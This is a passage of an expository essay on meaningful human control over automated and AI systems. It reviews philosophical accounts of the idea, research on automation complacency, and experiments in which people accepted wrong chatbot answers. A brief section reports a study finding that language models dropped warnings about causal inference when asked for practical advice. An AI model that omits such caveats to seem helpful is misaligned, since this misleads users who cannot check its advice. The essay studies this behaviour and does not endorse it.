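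The 2018 paper supports Calvert. It contrasts the view that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens with an argument by the legal scholar Mark Roorda. Roorda held that no operator need be involved at that stage if commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decided to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control doesn't require a person to be close to the effect in space or time. They add that being in the loop isn't enough for control, since the person may lack information or options.

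They reject Roorda's assumption that existing procedures will be enough. They also think a weapon of the kind available in 2018 would not be under meaningful control if it started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, because it couldn't respond to the relevant reasons. Their theory would therefore require human supervision in that setting, even though it doesn't require a human to have the final say.

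The "final say" reading is much closer to Article 36's original demand that an operator take a positive action in each attack. Later in their chapter, Liu and Xu report that Article 36 introduced the term and that accountability is still possible without constant operational control. The conflict therefore comes largely from confusing a campaign's demand with a philosophical theory of the same name.

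In the benefits office, a caseworker can sign every letter without having meaningful control. Suppose she has 90 seconds per letter, no access to the applicant's file or the statute, and no power to send a draft back. The office fails the tracking condition, because the letter would give a deadline of 60 days whatever the law required. Even if she remembered that the limit is 30, she couldn't change it. The office may also fail the tracing condition, because nobody involved meets both parts of it. The caseworker knows that applicants will hold her responsible, but she can't find out where the system tends to go wrong. The vendor's engineers know that it often gets deadlines wrong, but they assume that caseworkers correct them.

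Giving her time, access and authority would let her make a real final judgement and would greatly improve tracking, but it might still not be enough. If the system also summarises each file and tends to leave out medical notes, she could check every sentence of a letter against the summary and still approve a refusal that ignores the applicant's stay in hospital. She may never notice the pattern by reading one letter at a time.

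A different office might send some letters without approving each one. It lets the system handle only refusals where the applicant's income is over a fixed limit. The system copies the deadline from a table that a benefits lawyer updates whenever the law changes, instead of having the model generate it. Any file that contains a medical note or lacks a document goes to a caseworker. Before the office starts using the system, a supervisor changes test files one fact at a time and checks that the letters change as they should. She knows its usual mistakes, can switch it off, and puts her name on the letters as the person responsible for them.

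This process can meet both conditions. It also keeps the system away from situations it can't handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend this for automated cars, for example by giving them separate lanes. They present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so meeting both doesn't strictly prove that the letters are under control, but nothing in their account rules it out.

A final judgement on each output is therefore neither sufficient for meaningful human control nor always necessary. It is necessary in practice when only a person can respond to the reasons that matter, as with the applicant who was in hospital. A supervisor who has meaningful control would still have to open an applicant's file to give him the explanation he is owed.

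### Three ways to put a person in the loop

"Human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to separate them. It starts from the oracle machine, an idealised computer that can pause, write down a question and receive the answer from an outside source called the oracle. In the paper's version, the human is the oracle. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, not counting the person's power to stop the machine.

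In trivial monitoring, the person answers no real questions from the machine and can only let it finish or stop it. The machine's output depends only on its input (mathematically, it computes a total function on its own). In an endpoint action, the person answers exactly one real question and the answer becomes the output, which corresponds to a many-one reduction in mathematics. In an involved interaction, the person answers more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, which corresponds to a Turing reduction. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three designs with a route planner, and the designs also apply to the benefits letter.

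| Design | Route planner | Benefits letter |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The driver accepts or ignores a single route | The caseworker signs or refuses the draft |
| Endpoint action | The driver picks one of several routes | The caseworker edits the finished draft |
| Involved interaction | The planner asks about the trip as it works, and may end up suggesting the train | The caseworker and the system work through the claim together |

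A caseworker who can only sign or refuse a draft is classified as doing trivial monitoring, even if she has ample time and stops every wrong deadline. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a gatekeeper may have a crucial safety role, so "trivial" describes her influence on the content, not the value of her work. A caseworker who may edit the draft but has no time to read it is classified higher, yet she protects the applicant less.

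The mathematics also doesn't account for human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed series are computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2^20 (1,048,576) options, but a person can answer the questions and can't read the whole list. Chiodo and colleagues therefore combine their classification with a list of ways such arrangements fail, including faults in the AI, badly designed workflows, tired reviewers and unreasonable laws.

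One of their cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which they class as trivial monitoring. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but nobody had programmed it to recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing. It spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds and so bears some of the blame. But the car also failed the tracking condition, because it couldn't respond properly to a pedestrian in the road, which is a very strong reason to brake.

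Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where feasible, because the person can contribute knowledge and values earlier and has more chances to notice a problem. They claim that this brings an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and the clear attribution of responsibility. With an endpoint action, it is easy to say what the person did, but she may see only a credit score, with no idea how the system produced it. With involved interaction, she sees more of the process, but each of her answers changes what the system does next, which affects her next answer. If harm results, it may be impossible to separate her contribution from the system's, even with a complete log.

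The mathematics supports only part of this claim. More questions create more possible paths, so the result is harder to predict. Chiodo and colleagues then treat predicting an outcome as equivalent to explaining it afterwards, which is doubtful. Nobody can predict a whole game of chess, but a player may be able to find the losing move in the written record. Similarly, a reviewer can find the source of an error in the log if the caseworker typed "make it sixty days", but may not be able to if the error developed gradually over thirty exchanges. The trade-off therefore seems to be a tendency that depends on the case. It also matters less for tracing, which requires one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility, not a sentence-by-sentence division of blame.

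### When the reasons change during the work

The tracking condition is easiest to apply when people know what they want before the system acts, but someone writing with a chatbot often doesn't. She asks for a paragraph, finds an idea she hadn't thought of, and changes her plan.

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human*, argues that tracking needs revising for creative work. A person may write many prompts and choose the final version, yet still be selecting from possibilities that the system provided. A personalised image generator may have learned that an artist used to like blue without responding to her reasons for using blue in this picture. Cao proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which requires that the creator's reasons can develop during the work, that she reflects on them before adopting them, that they affect how the work continues, and that she can reject the system's default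 direction and take another. On this view, making the final choice doesn't by itself make her the author.

Cao's standard suits an essay better than a benefits letter, because the deadline in the letter shouldn't depend on reasons that occur to the caseworker while she writes. But her reasons for refusing the claim could also form while she writes. If she reads a persuasive draft first and comes to agree with it, the letter will match her reasons, even though she may have got them from the draft.

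*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) uses documentation to meet the tracing condition in AI-assisted scholarship. Authors would declare how they used AI, keep records of the process, and argue that those records show their own understanding and endorsement. Because compiling these records long afterwards is impractical, the paper recommends using AI to summarise them right after each working session, as its own author did. A reader could then see far more of the process than the usual line of acknowledgement shows. But the summaries are themselves AI outputs, so they are evidence of the author's understanding only if she checked them against the raw records.

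### Vagueness and measurement

Critics have called meaningful human control vague since governments first took it up. Liu and Xu report that the United States objects to the concept as subjective and ambiguous. They also report that it has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. Abbink and colleagues, including both of the 2018 philosophers, wrote in 2024 that its precise meaning was still an open question.

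The 2018 account is more definite than the slogan, but it leaves open which reasons are relevant and how responsive to them a system must be. Two officials could agree on how a drafting system behaves and still disagree about whether it is under control, because only one thinks it should factor in hospital stays. This is only partly a defect, because they disagree about how the office should treat sick applicants, which no technical definition could settle. Still, an office can't show that it meets the standard without first saying which reasons it has chosen.

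Even when people agree on the reasons, the conditions are hard to measure. Tracking concerns what a system would do if the facts were different, and an office can test only some of the possibilities. It can swap the benefit type in fifty files, but it can't try every way an applicant might describe his illness. Tracing requires someone "in the position to understand" the system, which is hard to verify when even its developers can't fully explain its outputs. Chiodo and colleagues also observe that it is easy to show that a human is in the loop but much harder to show how much that human will be asked to do.

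Calvert reviews attempts to make the standard usable. For weapons, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose if-then rules that determine the human action required from a weapon's mission, location and way of working. For automated driving, researchers place people on a scale from the driver, whose reasons concern how the car moves now, to designers, regulators and society, whose reasons concern what it should do in general. Calvert and others have also scored the tracing condition by estimating how much meaningful control each person connected with a car can exert. There has been less progress in surgery because most surgical robots still directly copy the surgeon's movements. Calvert considers the existing schemes too specific to their fields and proposes general principles and a framework for any autonomous system.

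A benefits office could borrow from these schemes by adopting a rule that a caseworker decides any claim whose file contains a medical note. It could also list everyone from the legislator to the caseworker, with what each knows about the system and can change. A score based on this list would be only as good as the estimates behind it, and a caseworker might score well for having the statute on her desk even if she never opens it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven saw the same problem with cars, and argue that designers need psychological and social research on whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part when needed.

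## Why people stop checking: findings from earlier automation

Process plants and airliners came to run largely by themselves long before there were automated cars. Their operators now mainly watched the instruments, and researchers wanted to know how well they did it. These machines did a few well-defined jobs, and operators usually had gauges to check them against.

### What automation leaves for people to do

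Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people do these tasks badly.

Vigilance experiments from around 1950 found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge argued that operators won't watch an automatic system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

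Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it does the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he can't check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why his judgement should prevail if the company automated the job because that judgement wasn't good enough. She concluded that the operator's monitoring task was impossible. A caseworker is in a similar position if she must approve drafts from a system that handles benefits law better than she does.

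Automation can also hide its own failures. A controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings steady until the fault is out of control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. She also wrote that if a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if others would be more efficient.

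Her paper is a short theoretical argument based on other people's studies, so it gives reasons to expect poor monitoring but doesn't measure it. In one study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

### Missed failures in the flight simulator

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experiments to measure the effect. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how many of those the participants caught.

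The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, either stayed constant at a low or high level or alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, if the routine's reliability was constant, participants were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of the constant routines were poor throughout, so a good record can't fully explain this result, and consistency seems to matter too. Parasuraman and Riley's review *Humans and Automation* lists both reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring, along with workload and how noticeable the signs of the automation's state are.

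When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. They could see the failures, then, but missed them when they also had two other tasks to do. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so the experiments couldn't show how well people would monitor over a whole shift.

In an experiment described in Skitka's NASA report and published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly simulated flights. Half had an aid that sometimes failed, and half had no aid. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. There were 100 events in all, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and the aid handled 88 of them correctly.

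| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | None to follow |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. The students with the aid still did better overall, because they gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong.

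The students' overall score of 88.67 is almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone. They also had a map and gauges that were always accurate, so they could have corrected all twelve of the aid's errors. On average, their supervision added less than one correct response in 100. An office that compared caseworkers with and without a drafting system could find the same five-point improvement and not notice that its caseworkers were correcting almost none of the system's errors.

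The students underestimated the aid on average, so overestimating it doesn't explain why they followed it. They thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, while the true figure for both was 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka's table also shows fewer errors among students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often. In the text she concludes the opposite, that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the table fits her figures better.

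Professional pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who were working for course credit and might simply not have cared. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

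People may not know whether they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A caseworker who sincerely says she looked up the deadline could be misremembering in the same way.

In the same study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only in a later analysis, so careful people may both feel accountable and check more. The lack of a significant effect from making pilots accountable gives some reason to doubt that a policy of "the user remains responsible" will make users check.

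Pairs of people made about as many errors as individuals in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with the co-pilot also working through multiplication problems. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor telling students that they must verify everything made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced only one of them. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

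### How attention moves elsewhere

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays a central role. It reports that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's training result fits this if "prevent" means eliminate, since her trained students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

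In the benefits office, a loss of attention might develop as follows.

1. The caseworker reads 200 drafts and finds nothing wrong, so she expects the next one to be right. This is a reasonable way to learn from experience.
2. She turns her attention to things that seem to need it more, such as the phone and the other letters in the queue. In the 1993 experiments, reliability affected people's monitoring only when they had other tasks.
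3. She misses signs of an error. She may even look straight at "60 days" without taking it in, much like an operator copying readings into a log.
4. Because she doesn't notice the error, she counts the letter as another success and has even less reason to check the next one.

In Skitka's simulation, a gauge in the red zone went back to a safe reading after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button, so a missed event soon disappeared from the screen. A wrong deadline may be discovered at a tribunal months later, and the caseworker may never hear about it.

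The last step distorts her experience because the less she checks, the better the system's record looks to her. Suppose that one draft in twenty has a wrong deadline and that a check finds half of these errors. If she checks all of the next 100 drafts, she has only about an 8% chance of finding no wrong deadlines. If she checks ten of them, the chance is about 78%.

The 1999 students don't fit the first step well, because they thought the aid was worse than it was and still followed its wrong instructions. Aviation Today lists other explanations the researchers considered: people prefer to make the least mental effort, put in less work when they share a task (even with a computer), and may treat a computer as an authority. The experiments can't show how much each contributes.

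Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" suggests a mistaken view of the causes and so leads to remedies that don't work. They argue that training and new procedures don't address every cause. Some errors may follow from a sensible inference. If an aid flags 94 out of 100 events, the absence of an alert is good evidence that nothing is happening. Someone who draws that conclusion isn't being careless, but she will still miss the other six events.

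*Humans and Automation* reports that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect an automated system, and that these alarms often arise because its designers ignored how rare the problem was. If one letter in 100 has a wrong deadline, a program that flags 90% of the wrong letters and 10% of the right ones will flag nine wrong letters and 99 right ones in every 1,000. A caseworker who finds that eleven of every twelve flags are false may start to ignore them all, including the correct ones.

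### When skipping a check is reasonable

Not everyone who skips a check is complacent, because checking takes time that might be better spent on something else. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, helps to tell the difference. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the output contains an error
- d is the chance that the check finds the error
- L is the loss if nobody finds it
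- c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an uncorrected error causes 200 minutes of rework and a check finds half of all errors. If one draft in ten is wrong, checking a draft saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 minutes of rework, compared with one minute if one draft in 100 is wrong.

Now suppose that a check takes three minutes, so that checking is worth the time only if more than 3% of drafts are wrong. A caseworker who skips the check when one draft in 100 is wrong is using her time sensibly, but she is complacent if she skips it when one in ten is wrong, perhaps because she hasn't noticed that the system has got worse. To know whether to check, she needs a fairly good idea of how often the system errs.

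The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong, and the caseworker would do only 20 minutes of the rework while colleagues did the rest. The check is then worth ten minutes to the office but only one minute to her, so spending three minutes on it makes sense for the office but not for her. Neither figure includes the applicant's loss. If losing his appeal is as bad as 2,000 minutes of work, a check is worth ten minutes even when only one draft in 100 is wrong.

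A caseworker can be complacent while acting entirely in her own interest, because the stakes include other people's losses. If her manager penalises her for sending fewer than forty letters a day, he gives her a reason to check less, since checking takes time.

Under this model, some of the errors made by the students Skitka tested may have been reasonable. They lost nothing if an imaginary aircraft missed a radio call, and looking at the gauges distracted them from steering. This explanation is less plausible for pilots who shut down an engine without confirming the fire, because doing so in a real aircraft could be dangerous.

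The model leaves out two things. First, a check can reveal how often the system makes mistakes, as well as whether one letter is right. Someone who never checks can't tell when an update has made the drafts worse, so an occasional check may be worthwhile even if the benefit to that one letter doesn't justify the effort. Second, people find fewer errors when they are tired, but the model treats d as fixed. A caseworker who checks every letter might still catch very few errors by the fortieth.

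### What carries over to generative AI

In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persisted. More recently, the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office work that AI agents do while a person watches for problems. The comparison is reasonable when the system is usually right and the person supervising it has other work. But generative AI differs from cockpit aids in several ways, most of which make checking harder.

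The cockpit aid reported a few kinds of event, and the students could check each report by glancing at an accurate gauge on the same screen. A letter can contain any number of claims, and checking it takes more work because the reader has to find a source for each one. Suppose one draft in ten has a wrong deadline, and each one that gets through loses 200 minutes. If rereading the letter catches one wrong deadline in twenty, it is worth spending up to one minute per draft on it. If looking up the statute catches all of them, that is worth up to twenty minutes.

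It is also harder to learn from experience how often a generative system errs than how reliable a fire alarm is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the performance of leading systems as "jagged", meaning they do some difficult tasks well but fail at others that seem simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture. A caseworker who has seen a model summarise a complicated medical file correctly therefore still knows little about whether it will get a deadline right.

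Generative AI also rarely comes with alarms, and the warnings that do appear in its answers may depend on how the user asks. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models included a warning about this limit in 92% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. When prompted for practical advice, they included it in only 7% to 18%. A short follow-up prompt to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71% of cases. The models could produce the warning, but a manager who wanted a recommendation would usually see it only if he already suspected the problem. The study did not measure how people responded to the answers.

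The false fire alarm in the simulator came to the pilots without an explanation, but a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer. Okumura notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that models give advice on very different subjects in the same voice, often to users who cannot verify it. Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions in ways that people could follow, and a model's explanation doesn't meet that demand if it has little to do with how the model produced the answer. Experiments with chatbots can test whether such explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

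The caseworker has one advantage over the people in the simulators, which is that her letter doesn't disappear after ten seconds and she doesn't have to steer while she reads it. In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was to monitor caught failures very efficiently. She may do so too if she can deal with one letter at a time, with the statute open beside her, but she loses most of that advantage when she has forty letters to send by five o'clock.

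## Experiments in which the public received wrong AI answers

Researchers have recently tested what members of the public do with a chatbot's answers when some are wrong. Most of the experiments use seeded errors, which are mistakes that experimenters deliberately put into an AI output to see whether people catch them.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, because with a ten-cent ball the bat alone would cost $1.10.

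In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone. The other 238 had a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could consult, ignore or overrule it. A hidden instruction made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Their own reasoning therefore made a difference of only about 13 percentage points, since the two rates would have been the same if they had been unable to tell good advice from bad.

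Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of the work but keeps thinking about the problem. Across their three experiments, participants followed the chatbot in 73.2% of the consultations in which it was wrong, and all of these count as surrender. In 19.7% they overrode it and solved the puzzle, which counts as offloading, and in 7.1% they rejected its answer but gave another wrong one. Because Shaw and Nave inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, as would someone who had already thought of the same wrong answer and only wanted confirmation.

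There may have been many such people, because the wrong advice was always the tempting answer. People without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong in the first experiment. Comparing the groups' accuracy gives a better idea of the harm.

| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
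| Third experiment, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average, including puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When people opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, so they were right at most 20.2% of the time. If they would have scored 45.8% alone, the wrong advice led them to miss a puzzle they would have solved in at least 25 of every 100 such cases. That effect is large, but much smaller than the 79.8% figure suggests.

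Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over good and bad advice, they were only about five points more accurate than people working alone. Participants who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the others.

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. About half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The time limit lowered accuracy on the baseline puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. With correct advice, people under the time limit still did far better than people with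 unlimited time did alone. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Its 450 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

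Even so, rewards and feedback protected people less than the doubling of overrides suggests. They also made people much better at solving the baseline puzzle alone. Compared with its own baseline, the motivated group did about 19 points worse with wrong advice, while the other group did 12 points worse. (Each person had only one baseline puzzle, so the difference between 19 and 12 may be chance.) Motivated people with a wrong chatbot did about as well as unmotivated people with no chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which repeatedly showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes. People rarely get such feedback in daily life.

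Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. Because the chatbot always explained its answers, the experiments do not show how much the explanations affected whether participants followed its advice.

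### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who don't know the answer to a question still decline to give one when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their chatbot, which ran on Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers. For example, it answered that Monica in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, "played by Monica Bellucci", drives an Alfa Romeo. The character is played by Paola Cortellesi and drives a Toyota.

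In the first experiment, people without the chatbot abstained on 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it abstained on 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers it had given earlier. This time the rates were 44% and 3%. Blank answers, random typing and "I don't know" all counted as abstentions.

The other three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In the last experiment, the AI answer appeared automatically next to each question, as AI answers now often do in search engines.

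| | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

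In the third experiment, without money at stake, people with AI abstained about 30 fewer times per 100 questions, but they also gave 17 fewer right answers. The AI answers must therefore have led some of them to give up a right answer that they knew or would have guessed.

Participants with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, close to what they would have got by copying every stored answer. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the stored answers as incorrect, but two of the 18 contain something that their own answer key accepts (a green turtle and a white uniform), so someone who copied them all could score up to 11%.

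Participants were also far more confident with AI. Only the second experiment included a question about confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, the average participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and the average participant without it about 7 cents. Money made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the second experiment, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. They also got more answers right when they had AI.

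Before collecting data, Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people would abstain more with money at stake but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the prediction. In the third, money raised abstention by nine points without AI and six points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Proportionally, the increase was larger with AI, where abstention rose from 1.7% to 7.8%. Money and AI seem to have affected abstention largely independently, and even with money at stake, people with AI abstained much less than people without it.

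The researchers argue that the fall in abstention can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who asks a friend about a film and gets a definite answer also stops saying "I don't know", and is usually right to. When the researchers put the same questions to three newer commercial models in July 2026, all three failed on the question about Monica's car but often answered the others correctly. A participant used to such models therefore had some reason to believe what she read. Confidence of 76 out of 100 in a detail she couldn't confirm from memory seems harder to defend.

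### When the task is to check

In both of these studies, people had a question to answer and could use the AI if they wanted. A reviewer instead starts with the AI's answer and has to decide whether it is right. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people this task with ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure "according to the AI", and participants were asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

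Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and there was no difference in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. If an office makes caseworkers justify each rejection of a draft in writing, it can expect them to reject fewer drafts, both good and bad. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a wrong deadline is than an unnecessary correction.

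Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was garbled, for example by swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. Participants could find both types by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. One suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

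A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues think the participants may already have been doing their best. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of its errors, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The order of events is clearer here because the researchers asked about these attitudes a week before the task, though fewer than half of the participants took that survey.

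### Seeing the system fail

For the first three tables, Beck's participants got no direct feedback on whether the AI was right. In an experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the diagram they wanted. The computer picked a random price, and they paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. This rule gives people a reason to bid what they think the tool is worth.

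Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had worked as well for participants as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have doubted whether they could.

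The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. People may therefore treat a mistake on an easy task as no more of a warning than one on a hard task. But the experiment measured willingness to use a tool, and participants did not have to decide whether to accept a particular wrong output.

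### Summaries and plans

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into the chatbot's answers. Participants also had a search engine on the same screen. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling and pasting, and checked how much of the misinformation ended up in participants' final work.

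People who accepted more of the errors tended not to read the task carefully, to copy whole sections and to return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it. The reply to a follow-up question comes from the same source as the mistake, so it isn't an independent check, though asking can feel like checking. People who caught more of the errors read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. This doesn't prove that careful reading protected them, since people who know more about a subject may also work differently. The time limits were tight enough that participants needed the chatbot, and the researchers had told them to use it.

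An AI summary can mislead people even when no one has planted an error in it. Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. The university reported in *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* that people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, though no one made an actual purchase. The university describes this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

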